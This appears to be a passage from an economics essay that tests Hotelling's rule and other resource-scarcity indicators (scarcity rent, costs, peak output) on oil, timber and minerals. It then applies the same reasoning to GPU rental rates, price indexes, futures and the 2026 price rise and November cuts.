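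Davis and Cairns (1999) defended the theory but not the simple formula. The formula assumes that owners can sell their oil whenever they like, but underground pressure limits how fast it comes up, and pressure falls as the field empties. They accounted for this limit, for regulations on output, and for a net price that grows more slowly than the discount rate. With reasonable numbers, they got a coefficient of about 0.5.

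A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an owner can produce only a fixed fraction, a, of the remaining oil each year. Let r be the discount rate and g the yearly growth of the net price. Adding up the discounted income gives

value per barrel = (P − C) × a / (a + r − g)

If g equals r, as in the simplest Hotelling model, the fraction is 1 and the valuation principle holds. Otherwise the barrel is worth less. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the values per dollar of net price are:

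| Growth of the net price | 5% of remaining oil produced a year | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Adelman's figure of one half fits a field that produces a tenth of its remaining oil each year and buyers who expect no growth in the net price. It also fits slower production and some expected growth, so the sale price alone is not enough to infer what buyers expect.

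A developed reserve includes the wells already drilled. Suppose oil sells for $40 a barrel and costs $10 to pump, and that a $6 million well will yield 300,000 barrels. The net price is $30 a barrel, but $20 of that repays the cost of the well. Ignoring delays, the undrilled oil is worth only $10 a barrel. Much of the net price is therefore a return on equipment, and even the sale price of developed reserves overstates the scarcity rent.

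### Timber auctions and the cost of discovery

Old-growth timber comes closer to a direct measurement. The trees are several hundred years old, so loggers are effectively using up a fixed stock. In the Pacific Northwest of the United States, logging companies bid at regular public auctions for the right to cut tracts of old-growth forest. The winning bid, or stumpage price, is what a company will pay for uncut timber, so it is a reasonable proxy for scarcity rent.

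Livernois, Thille and Zhang (2006) tested a version of Hotelling's rule that allows for the value of the land the trees occupy. Their regression resembled Farrow's, but the coefficient implied a believable interest rate of 8.6 percent. They could not reject the rule, though the test had low power because stumpage prices fluctuate so much. Livernois considered these the most favourable results for the rule so far. He suggested that they differed from the results for minerals because the researchers could observe the rent instead of estimating it, and because loggers' expectations about how much old forest remained probably changed little during the period.

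Timber was the one sector where Barnett and Morse had found signs of scarcity. In 1968 and again in 1978, the government took a considerable stock of old-growth timber off the market for Redwood National Park in California, which gave economists something like an experiment. Berck and Bentley (1997) used the valuation principle to estimate how much this raised the value of the remaining private timber, and the data were consistent with the restrictions that Hotelling's rule placed on their model.

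Where there are no auctions, exploration spending can help estimate the scarcity rent. Devarajan and Fisher (1982) considered the idea that a company explores until finding one more barrel costs as much as that barrel is worth in the ground. The cost of discovery, which companies record, can then stand in for the rent. It understates the rent if each find uses up an easy prospect and makes the next one harder. An owner who values a barrel at $20, but expects finding it now to add $4 to later exploration costs, will stop exploring when discovery costs reach $16.

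Discovery costs are also difficult to estimate. Malischek and Tode tried many formulas relating uranium discoveries to exploration spending. None showed discoveries both rising with spending at a diminishing rate and declining as past finds accumulated. They settled for one that omits the decline, in which doubling spending yields about 40 percent more uranium. Changes in technology make estimation harder still, as they did for extraction costs. Cuddington and Moss estimated in 2001 that the cost of finding natural gas in the United States rose by about 2.7 percent a year, but would have risen by about 22 percent a year without technical progress.

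### How much of the oil price is rent

Hart and Spiro (2011), in *The elephant in Hotelling's room*, questioned the common assumption that scarcity rent makes up much of the price of oil and coal. They drew on earlier empirical studies, simple calculations of past and future rent shares, and possible theoretical explanations. They concluded from all three that rents had been marginal or non-existent in the past and almost certainly did not dominate prices in 2011. They expected factors other than scarcity rent to shape prices in the coming decades as well.

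Compound growth makes their historical claim plausible. Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel today and $30 of that is rent. If the rent has grown by 5 percent a year in real terms, it was $2.62 fifty years ago. If it had been $10 then, the same growth would have raised it to about $115 now, nearly twice the price of the oil. Large discoveries could have interrupted the growth, but only by reducing the rent to a low level again.

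The enormous margins that some producers earn don't reflect scarcity alone. In 2019 Saudi Arabia could produce a barrel of oil for $5 to $8, and oil sold for around $60, but this gap also reflects unusually cheap wells and the power of OPEC. The rent that matters for the price is the rent on the most expensive oil that companies still choose to produce.

*The Economic and Environmental Consequences of the Petroleum Industry Extensive Margin* (Benini, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) estimates price minus marginal cost for individual oilfields around the world. Selling prices for individual fields are not published, so the researchers inferred them from the density and sulphur content of each field's crude. Heavy oil from Venezuela and oil sands in Canada made up the least profitable 1 percent of world production. A barrel in the ground is worth much less there than in a low-cost field, so a single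 figure for the rent on oil can mislead.

*Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) found that drilling in Texas responded strongly to oil prices, while output from existing wells did not. Between 1990 and 2008, a 10 percent higher price was associated with roughly 6 percent more drilling. *Trophy Hunting vs. Manufacturing Energy* likewise found that natural gas producers respond to price mainly through drilling.

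Pressure is again the explanation. It limits a well's maximum flow, so an owner who slows the well this year cannot pump all the postponed oil next year. It therefore usually pays to run the well at full flow, whatever the price. Hotelling's argument depends on a choice between producing now and producing later, which the owner makes before drilling. Anderson and colleagues therefore applied a modified rule to the revenue from drilling a well, minus the cost of drilling it. Drilling costs also rose with the oil price, so some of the gain from a higher price went to drilling suppliers instead of the owners of the oil.

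### Why the two routes disagree

The estimates from cost data mostly reject Hotelling's rule, whereas Miller and Upton's first test supported it. One reason is that Farrow and Young followed rents over several years, so any surprise during that time counted against the rule, while Miller and Upton compared companies' values with net prices at the same date.

They also measured different things. An oil company with producing wells is worth more when oil is profitable, so its share price would follow net prices even if scarcity rent were zero. Only a coefficient of 1 favours the simple Hotelling model. The results also seem to depend on the type of data. *Re-examining the Hotelling Valuation Principle* noted that earlier studies using market data supported the principle, while those using basin totals rejected it. Given Miller and Upton's second result and the evidence from sales, a coefficient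 well below 1 is the better estimate for oil.

The two methods agree more closely on the size of the rent, at least for minerals. The nickel studies found a small rent after removing the effect of market power, and the oil evidence suggests that much of the net price covers the cost of wells. If rent is 5 percent of the price, news that doubles the rent raises the price by only 5 percent, which is easy to miss when prices often move by 15 percent in a year. While the rent stays that small, the price mainly follows extraction costs, demand and market power, and is a poor indicator of the remaining stock.

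A small rent can accurately signal plenty, but it can also come from a market that fails to account for future scarcity. Kronenberg (2008), in *Should We Worry About the Failure of the Hotelling Rule?*, argued that the difference depends on why prices depart from Hotelling's path. If the cause is extraction costs, exploration or technical progress, the market may still be using the resource at a sensible rate. If owners fear losing their deposits, or are manoeuvring against one another, the market is likely to use it up too fast. Nickel, with reserves equal to 70 years' extraction, looks like the first case, and oil before 1973 looks like the second if Johany and Mead were right about the threat of nationalisation.

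## Whether markets know enough for prices to warn

A scarcity rent can also be small because owners do not realise how little is left. Norgaard (1990), in *Economic indicators of resource scarcity*, turned this possibility into an argument against price, cost and rent alike. Richard Norgaard, a resource economist at Berkeley, had worked out most of the reasoning in *The Scarcity of Resource Economics* (1986). The argument has four steps:

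1. Prices, costs and rents reveal scarcity only if the people who allocate a resource know how scarce it is and act on that knowledge.
2. If they know, economists could simply ask them.
3. If they do not know, the indicators are as likely to reflect their ignorance as the true state of the resource.
4. Nobody can tell whether they know without already knowing whether the resource is scarce.

If all four are true, the indicators are either unnecessary or unreliable, and economists cannot find out which.

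Economists have a theory of how owners should use a resource they know to be scarce, and they use it to infer scarcity from what owners do. Norgaard replied that this inference works only if the owners behave optimally. A rise in unit cost indicates scarcity if companies know which deposits are cheapest to mine and dig those first. Rent is a good indicator if owners know the total stock of each quality of ore. Price is the sum of cost and rent, so using it as an indicator requires both kinds of knowledge.

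### Testing the steps

Step 1 is true if "reveal" means "prove", but a partly informed market may still produce a partly reliable price, which can be useful evidence. Even a perfectly informed market, though, may set a price that ignores later needs. Norgaard pointed out that future generations cannot bid for resources today, and if only people now alive have rights to a resource, using all of it now can count as efficient.

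Step 2 is the weakest. The economist Friedrich Hayek opposed central planning because he thought no planner could gather all the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* summarises his view that markets in effect calculate a solution without bringing this knowledge together, and notes that he doubted people could put all of it into words. For example, a geologist's hunch about a rock formation can affect a company's bid for a lease, though it would never appear in a survey answer.

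Suppose 100 owners each estimate the total stock of a metal, with independent errors of about 40 percent. If the market price weighted all the estimates equally, its error would be only about 4 percent (40/√100). But if all the owners relied on the same geological survey that was wrong by 30 percent, averaging would not remove that error.

Expert forecasts have a poor record too. Lenssen and Flavin noted in 1996 that many reports from the early 1970s had overestimated nuclear power use in the mid-1990s by a factor of six, and that leading studies from the early 1980s had overestimated the later cost of oil by a factor of almost five.

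Those mistakes support step 3, since traders and forecasters probably shared many of the same beliefs. In *On Borrowed Time?*, Tilton (2019) considered geological unknowns a particular problem in predicting mineral prices. Traders may also have little reason to look far ahead. Aage (1984) suspected that they look 5 to 10 years ahead, and Ray (1984) guessed 10 to 20. Still, "as likely" is too strong. Ignorance makes a price less informative, but how much less depends on the size of the errors and how many traders share them.

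Step 4 does not account for hindsight. Economists can compare old prices with what happened later, or check whether companies' past reserve estimates were accurate. But a good record in ordinary shortages does not guarantee that owners would foresee exhaustion, and anyone with enough geological data to check what owners know needs the price less. Norgaard himself thought that outside information could make the reasoning less circular, and he wanted economists to study the physical quality of deposits alongside natural scientists.

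Farrow and Krautkraemer (1991) commented on the essay in *Economic indicators of resource scarcity*, and Norgaard (1991) replied in the same issue that economists can test only whether the people allocating a resource believe it is scarce. This claim is easier to defend than the original four steps. It also leaves prices with some value, because the beliefs of people who risk their own money are evidence, especially when those people have different sources of information.

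### The Mayflower problem

Shared ignorance can push costs in one direction for a long time. An example is the Mayflower problem, named after the ship that brought English settlers to Massachusetts in 1620. In Ricardo's theory, farmers use the best land first. The settlers could not, because they did not know where in North America it was. Later farmers moved west to better soil, so the cost of growing food could fall even as less land remained unused.

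American oil followed a similar pattern. In a 1944 study of mining that Norgaard quoted, Barger and Schurr found that the new oil and gas fields that had replaced declining ones also had more productive wells. Costs that fall for this reason do not show that technology is outpacing the decline in resource quality, because quality has not yet declined.

Reynolds (1999), in *The mineral economy*, modelled how falling prices and costs can falsely signal decreasing scarcity. In his model they keep falling until late in depletion. The mechanism is easiest to see in a simplified example. Suppose a region contains 1,000 equal deposits, but nobody knows the total. Each time companies find another 200, they learn enough to halve the cost of finding one, other things being equal. But fewer deposits remain, so each search is also less likely to succeed. The cost is proportional to

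1 / [(1 − x) × 2<sup>5x</sup>]

where x is the share of deposits already found.

| Deposits found | Cost per deposit, region of 1,000 | Cost per deposit, unlimited region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 200 | $63 | $50 |
| 400 | $42 | $25 |
| 600 | $31 | $13 |
| 800 | $31 | $6 |
| 900 | $44 | $4 |
| 950 | $74 | $4 |
| 980 | $167 | $3 |

The cost falls until companies have found 71 percent of the deposits, and does not return to its starting level until they have found more than 96 percent. If they find 20 deposits a year, the cost passes $100 again less than two years before they find the last one. In the first half of the process, an observer would need to know how fast companies should be learning to notice that costs were falling more slowly than in an unlimited region.

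The example leaves out scarcity rent, which is reasonable only because nobody knows how many deposits the region holds. If owners knew there were 1,000, they would start holding some back well before costs rose, and the price would start rising sooner.

Known reserves can mislead as well. *Costly Exploration, Stochastic Discoveries, and the Effect on Proven Reserve* (Ekeland, Schlenker and colleagues, 2021) takes up an older model by Arrow and Chang, in which identical deposits are scattered at random across an unexplored area. In the related theory of *Optimal Exploration and Price Paths of a Nonrenewable Commodity with Stochastic Discoveries*, companies explore again whenever reserves drop to a critical level, which rises as the unexplored area shrinks. Larger reserves when exploration resumes therefore indicate more scarcity. While unexplored land remains, the price may jump up or down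 with each round of exploration, and it is expected to rise no faster than the interest rate. Price records from this period therefore tend to fail tests of Hotelling's rule.

### Peak output compared with price, cost and rent

Many people outside economics watch production instead of prices. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil output would follow a bell-shaped curve and peak around 1970. It did peak then, but at 4.1 billion barrels a year instead of the 3 billion he expected. His forecasts for other fuels were less accurate. He expected world coal output to peak at about 6.4 billion tonnes in 2150, but it reached that level in 2007 and kept growing.

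James L. Smith (2010), in *On The Portents of Peak Oil*, tested whether a peak in output is a better indicator of scarcity than price, cost or rent. He used Brown and Field's test, which is whether an indicator moves in a consistent direction when something unexpectedly makes the resource more or less scarce. He did not test which indicator moves first, but an early signal is of little use if nobody can tell whether it means more scarcity or less.

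In Smith's main scenario, owners have 4,000 units of a resource that costs $20 a unit to extract, and a backstop costs $100 a unit. The discount rate is 10 percent, and a price increase of 1 percent reduces purchases by 0.35 percent. Demand grows by 1.5 percent a year at any given price. The price starts at $26.61 and reaches $100 after 26 years, when the resource runs out. Output peaks after about nine years. Smith then changed one assumption at a time. The starting rents below are the starting price minus the starting extraction cost.

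| Change | Effect on scarcity | Starting price | Starting rent | Share used by the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $26.61 | $6.61 | 36% |
| Demand grows 2.75% a year | More | $28.50 | $8.50 | 100% |
| Stock 25% smaller | More | $30.64 | $10.64 | 21% |
| Demand grows 0.5% a year | Less | $25.10 | $5.10 | 0% |
| Demand 25% lower | Less | $23.76 | $3.76 | 48% |
| Cost drops once to $15 | Less | $22.42 | $7.42 | 21% |
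| Cost falls 3% a year | Less | $27.72 | $7.72 | 40% |

The peak in output is the least useful of these indicators. Greater scarcity can delay the peak or bring it forward, and so can reduced scarcity. When demand grows fast, output keeps rising until the resource is gone, so the peak gives no warning.

Rent moves the wrong way in both cases where extraction becomes cheaper, because cheaper extraction makes ore in the ground more valuable. Price moves the wrong way only when cost falls gradually. Owners then hold back some ore to extract more cheaply later, which raises today's price by $1.11. After ten years the price is about $35, compared with $37 in the main scenario. When unit cost moves, it moves in the right direction, but it does not react to changes in demand or stock size. Smith concluded that none of the four is reliable. Price does best in his table, but six chosen scenarios cannot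 show how often it would mislead in a real market.

These results raise a separate problem from Norgaard's, since everyone in Smith's scenarios has perfect information. Smith also argued that economists had been looking at the wrong kind of price change. A price change suggests that a resource is scarcer than people thought only if it departs from the path owners expected, and in practice that path is hard to identify. He recommended studying costs, technology, demand and market structure directly. Stern, in *The Theory of Natural Resource Scarcity Indicators*, likewise preferred using models of supply and demand and scenarios of the future to searching for a perfect indicator.

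### Oil from 1998 to 2008

Between 1998 and July 2008, the real price of oil rose about eleven-fold, to $145 a barrel, but four months later it was about $55. The rise averaged more than 25 percent a year, much faster than any plausible interest rate, so by Hotelling's reasoning owners cannot have expected it.

People drew very different conclusions from the rise. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère had predicted in *Scientific American* in March 1998 that output of conventional oil would begin to decline within about ten years, and people who agreed with them saw the price as confirmation. The economist James Hamilton attributed the rise to strong demand and stagnating world production. Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager, told the US Senate in May 2008 that money flowing into commodity funds was driving prices up.

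The fall from $145 to $55 is hard to explain by geology, because the amount of oil in the ground did not change much in four months. Hamilton's explanation fits better. In the short run, drivers and factories can hardly reduce their use of oil. If a 1 percent price increase reduces purchases by only 0.05 percent, and output stays the same, a drop in demand of just under 5 percent is enough to lower the price from $145 to $55. With Smith's long-run figure of 0.35 percent, the same fall would require a 29 percent drop in demand. The world economy was sliding into recession that autumn, so a small drop in demand was to be expected.

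Some observers had traced the 2008 price spike to doubts about Saudi Arabia's reserves. Smith thought this unlikely because, in his scenario, losing a quarter of the entire stock raises the long-run price path by only 15 percent at the start, though he acknowledged that the immediate reaction would be larger. The speculation theory is also incomplete, because funds that only trade futures take no oil off the market. For their trading to have caused the spike, somebody else must have stored more oil or produced less.

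Long-dated futures predicted oil prices no better than the current price did. In May 2008, oil for delivery in December 2016 traded at close to $140, as traders expected a lasting shortage. By December 2016, fracking had greatly increased American output, and oil cost a little over $50. Traders had earlier failed to foresee the decade of expensive oil that began in 1998.

### When a price can give early warning

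For a price to rise well before a shortage, some owners or traders must have information about it. They don't have to agree or know everything, but their mistakes must be at least partly independent. Independent mistakes are more likely where several companies have drilled and measured the deposits themselves than where everyone depends on one government's reserve figures.

Those who expect a shortage must also be able to profit from it long before it comes, by buying deposits or contracts for distant delivery. Even then, discounting weakens the signal more the further off the shortage is. Suppose a shortage will add $50 to the value of a barrel. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a buyer could justify paying $31 more today for a barrel in the ground if the shortage is 10 years away, but only $7 more if it is 40 years away. At 10 percent, the figures are $19 and about $1. A one-dollar increase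 in the price of oil would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Finally, for prices to warn of a future shortage, someone must be able to hold supply back now and sell it later. American hunters could not do this with the passenger pigeon, because another hunter could shoot any bird they spared. Brown and Field noted that the price hardly moved as the species went extinct. Oil companies can delay drilling, and metal traders can fill warehouses. Machine hours cannot be stored, so a shortage expected next year does not raise today's rental rate in this way. It can still raise the price of the machine, or of a contract that runs into next year.

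## GPU rental rates

A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for an hour. GPUs are manufactured rather than drawn from a fixed stock, so Hotelling's argument doesn't apply, and there is no reason to expect rental rates to rise at the rate of interest. A rate far above cost contains a quasi-rent. When the quasi-rent is high, rates usually fall later, as long as manufacturers can build more GPUs.

### What an hour costs to supply

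To judge how much of a rate is quasi-rent, an analyst needs the rate at which a new machine just pays for itself:

hourly rate = purchase price × (interest + expected loss of value) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation) + running cost

The purchase price includes the GPU's share of the server and network. Interest is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. The expected loss of value is the share of the purchase price that the machine is expected to lose in a year as it wears out and better chips appear. Utilisation is the fraction of the year's 8,760 hours that customers pay for. Running cost covers electricity, staff and space.

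Suppose a machine costs $40,000 per GPU, interest is 12 percent, the yearly loss of value is 20 percent, utilisation is 80 percent and running cost is $0.40 an hour. The owner has to recover $12,800 a year from 7,008 paid hours, or $1.83 an hour. Adding the running cost gives a break-even rate of $2.23. If interest rises to 20 percent, the break-even rate rises by a fifth to $2.68, although GPUs are no scarcer.

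| Change from the example | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| None | $2.23 |
| Interest of 20% | $2.68 |
| Purchase price of $50,000 | $2.68 |
| Utilisation of 60% | $2.84 |
| Loss of value of 35% a year | $3.08 |
| Loss of value of 10% a year | $1.66 |

More expensive credit and more expensive GPUs raise the rental rate in the same way, so the rate alone cannot show which of them has changed.

A GPU's loss of value is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what people will pay for old chips years from now. SemiAnalysis recalled that in late 2025 most observers expected a steep fall, and financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years. A few months later, some customers were renewing contracts for Nvidia's H100 chip at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Owners who conclude that chips keep their value longer can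 accept a lower rate on new machines.

The formula gives the rental rate that makes a new machine worth buying, which may be far from the market rate. In any given month the number of machines is fixed, so demand determines the market rate. An increase in interest rates does not change rental rates at first. It discourages companies from ordering machines, which leaves the fleet smaller than it would have been, and rental rates rise only when demand outgrows that fleet. In a glut, owners would accept anything above the running cost, 40 cents in the example, because they have already paid for the machine.

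In early December 2026 the quasi-rent appeared to be very large. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, reported that the B200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, rented for $8.92 an hour on the index of the company Ornn. According to Ornn, income at such rates repays the chip's purchase cost in about nine months. At 80 percent utilisation, that is 5,256 paid hours, which implies a cost of about $47,000. With the example's other numbers, the break-even rate is about $2.55, so more than $6 of the $8.92 would be quasi-rent. Even an owner who expected the chip to lose 60 percent of its value in a year would break even at about $5.20.

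### H100 rates from 2023 to spring 2026

H100 rental rates peaked at close to $8 an hour and then fell for about two years. The table below shows selected prices from the history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of prices.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand rates | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
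| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

The composite index fell by 57 percent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, while the midpoint of the one-year range fell by about 43 percent. Customers with contracts always paid far less than the $8 peak, so measuring the decline from that peak exaggerates how much cheaper the H100 became for most users.

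The one-year rate for H100s then rose 38 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The industry had expected H100 rates to keep falling as cloud companies installed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply. A rising rate for an older chip while better ones are arriving is stronger evidence of a shortage than a high rate for the newest model.

Over the same five months, the composite index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80, even though demand jumped. The reason seems to be that cloud companies rarely change their on-demand prices, which apply to customers who rent by the hour without a contract, so the machines sold out at the old price. SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some renters were dividing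 up their clusters and subletting the parts.

### The rise after March

Later in the year, on-demand rates rose too. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who runs the index provider Silicon Data, said rates for the H100, its predecessor the A100, and the B200 had risen 15 to 20 percent since January. Her figures cover neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

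Rates for newer chips rose much more. SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at $3.68 in April. According to Сизов, the SemiAnalysis index then rose from $5.52 to $6.62 in the three months to early December, while Ornn's rose from $6.38 to $8.92. Ornn's H200 index reached almost $7.80 on 11 November before falling to $6.53 later that month.

The H100 cost $2.74 on an index of completed rentals in mid-October, less than half the H200 rate. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, which probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two figures may describe different kinds of rental, which is a good reason not to join them into one series.

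### How the indexes are built

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that transaction index with a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same week. The transaction index covered completed rentals at neoclouds, gave more weight to large rentals, and adjusted unusually high or low prices. The advertised median came from 36 on-demand listings from 34 providers, collected before the week had ended.

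The 22 percent difference therefore has several causes. Customers who rent a lot get discounts, and a median counts a small provider's listing as much as a big one's. A provider can also keep advertising a price when it has no GPUs left to rent. Neither figure is wrong, but a rise from $2.74 one month to $3.53 the next would not be evidence that rental rates had increased if an analyst had switched sources in between.

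SemiAnalysis bases its one-year contract index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which it checks against transaction data. It argues that public listings miss most of the market because companies usually negotiate contracts of six months or more in private, without publishing the price. However, a monthly survey is slow, and its results depend on whom the researchers know.

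For the company's hourly composite index, software collects prices from clouds, marketplaces and brokers, reduces them to one price per provider, and takes an average that gives more weight to the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. For the H100, it gradually blends in the survey results. When a provider's price is missing, the index uses the last accepted one for a while, and a limit on sudden moves removes implausible jumps. These rules keep one bad data point from distorting the index, but they could also delay its response when a provider that has charged the same price for months raises it by a third.

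In early December, three indexes put the B200's rental price at $6.62, $8.24 and $8.92. The middle figure came from an S&P Platts index launched the week before. According to Sizov, most of the data come from neoclouds, while hyperscalers do more of their business through long contracts. The indexes were more consistent in the direction of change than in the price level, although Ornn's rose 40 percent in three months and SemiAnalysis's only 20 percent.

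Some index providers also do business in the market they measure. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and sells research to investors, and Silicon Data has an affiliated broker, Compute Exchange. These businesses give them information that outsiders lack and a commercial interest in the market's growth.

### Contracts and the marginal hour

SemiAnalysis divides the market by contract length. Rentals of less than three months use mostly leftover capacity. Contracts of three months to about three years serve smaller AI companies and large ones that need extra machines. AI labs dominate the four- and five-year deals, which often cover 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

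A lab that signed a five-year contract in 2025 keeps paying the agreed rate even if the index doubles. The published rates therefore measure the current cost of renting one more GPU, and are a poor guide to a lab's average cost. The cost of one more GPU is more useful for detecting a binding constraint, because it is what companies pay to expand. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year rate the most sensitive, since it reflects demand that larger buyers cannot satisfy elsewhere.

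An index of hourly rates does not capture changes in contract terms, which can make a rental more expensive even when the quoted rate stays the same. In early 2026, providers began to demand longer commitments and larger prepayments, both of which raise the customer's cost. Prepayments above 20 percent had been unusual for deals of four years or more, but AI companies were now agreeing to them.

### Futures and the slope of the price curve

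CME had hoped to launch GPU futures in October. Each contract represents one month's rental of an H100 or a B200 and tracks Silicon Data's hourly index (财联社, *AI算力开启金融化时代*, 2026). Silicon Data already publishes a forward curve, which gives rental rates for up to 36 months ahead.

Storage limits how far an oil futures price can rise above today's price. Suppose oil costs $60 a barrel, and a year's interest and storage cost $5. If oil for delivery next year sold for $70, a trader could buy a barrel now, store it and make a certain profit of $5. Traders doing this push up today's price, so an expected shortage raises the price before the shortage arrives. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that this reasoning does not apply to computing, because an unused GPU-hour cannot be stored.

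Of all the GPU price data, the forward curve therefore comes closest to the early warning that economists hoped to get from scarcity rent.

The slope of the futures curve can mislead, however, because a contract for H100 hours in two years' time is for a chip that will be older by then. Suppose the H100 rents for $2.74 an hour today and competition from better chips normally lowers its rate by 15 percent a year. If scarcity did not change, the rate in two years would be $1.98. With a two-year futures price of $2.30, the curve would slope downwards even though traders expected computing to become scarcer. A future for a fixed amount of computing on any chip would avoid this problem, but the planned contracts are for particular chips.

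SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that, in early curves, long-term contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rentals, because some companies were willing to pay more than the current rate to secure GPUs for later. Customers who commit for longer normally get a discount, so a premium suggests that these companies feared they would not be able to get GPUs at all.

The forward curve has not been a reliable forecast. Silicon Data's head of research said in TechCrunch, as reported in Ukrainian by Сизов, that rental rates had risen faster over the past year than forward prices had implied. Oil traders similarly failed to foresee the long price rise of the 2000s, which peaked in 2008. Until the futures trade in volume, the curve also reflects fewer people risking their own money than an oil curve does.

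### Rates per unit of performance

Customers want computation, and the amount they get from a GPU-hour keeps changing. A B200 at $8.92 an hour has to do about 3.3 times as much work as an H100 at $2.74 to be equally good value. If the best available chip goes from $5 to $9 an hour while its output doubles, the hourly rate rises by 80 percent and the cost per unit of computation falls by 10 percent.

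Following a single chip model avoids this problem, but the chip ages, as with the futures. Dividing the rate by performance would be better, but there is no single agreed measure of performance. SemiAnalysis noted that the GB300, which links 72 GPUs in one system, is best for running very large models, while H100s can offer the best value for training. An index of cost per unit of computation could therefore rise for one use and fall for the other, just as the choice of deflator can change the trend in a metal's real price.

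Some analysts look instead at the price of tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Phillips (2026) observed in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rates rose. In Ornn's data, the B200 index rose by 48 percent between late August and late November, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million.

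If Anthropic's profit margin and mix of models had stayed the same, each dollar of GPU rental would have had to produce almost twice as many tokens, and each GPU-hour almost three times as many. More efficient software may explain part of the fall in token prices, but Phillips attributed it to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so lower margins probably explain another part. Companies that absorb higher computing costs to win customers can keep token prices falling during a GPU shortage, at least for a while.

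### Demand, chip supply or credit

SemiAnalysis attributed the rise in rental rates in early 2026 mainly to demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion three months later. Image and video generators and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, were also using more computing. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI tools returned five to ten times what they cost, so rates could go much higher before customers cut back.

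Supply was also a problem. Memory had become more expensive, and server manufacturers raised their prices by considerably more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters. The AI labs renewed their contracts for old H100s and H200s, which kept those machines from returning to the market.

In June, JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, according to figures quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If that is roughly right, supply grew by about 60 percent in a year when rental rates rose, so demand must have grown even faster. The supply problems made the shortage worse by slowing the growth in shipments.

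Some of that demand may have been precautionary. Customers who had found GPUs refused to give them up, and cloud companies ordered more hardware because they expected prices to rise. Such buying raises rates quickly, but it can also reverse quickly once people expect to be able to find machines next month.

The case that tighter credit raised rental rates is weaker, mainly because of the timing. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* describes a lending market that depends on guarantees from large companies, and warns that lenders will run out of projects once those companies can guarantee no more. Phillips expected rising borrowing costs to make AI more expensive to provide. But much of the evidence of tighter lending dates from late 2026, a year after H100 contract rates began rising. By November 2026 the bonds of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, had fallen to record lows, and the finance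 arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise was refusing to lend to specialised AI cloud start-ups.

Tighter credit can lower GPU rental rates at first, because a neocloud with heavy debts needs income right away and may cut its price to rent out idle machines. Rates rise later because the clusters that nobody would finance are not built.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor with large holdings in AI, expects demand to keep rental rates high for much longer. In a letter to his fund's clients, he rejected the view that GPUs are an ordinary commodity that will soon be in surplus. He thinks AI systems that speed up AI research will make computing far more valuable, and he expects rates of hundreds of dollars an hour. At $200 an hour, a $47,000 machine would pay for itself in about ten days of continuous use. Such profits would give manufacturers a strong incentive to build more chips or charge more for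 them, so the forecast can hold only if chip production stays limited for a long time or chip prices rise as well.

### The price cuts of November 2026

In the last week of November, many news outlets reported that the GPU market was cooling. Parekh traced most of the stories through The Information, a technology news site, to a note that SemiAnalysis sent to its clients on 24 November. The Information quoted the note as describing "signs of a broader pricing cooldown". The note's main example was SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its data centres.

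According to the fullest public account of the note, a Chinese-language article by SpaceX资讯 (2026) titled *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, SpaceX had cut the rate for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from between $15 and $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12. Small customers now paid about the same rate as Anthropic and Google did for large blocks, so they no longer paid a premium for access to scarce machines. Weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis had found that rates were still rising.

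According to the second item, Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s rented from SpaceX, whereas IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reported only that it might not. SpaceX was already offering the chips to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate of $6.53. That offer is in effect a forward price. Some of the discount is for size and some for the chips' age, but it also suggests that SpaceX did not expect the autumn's rates to last.

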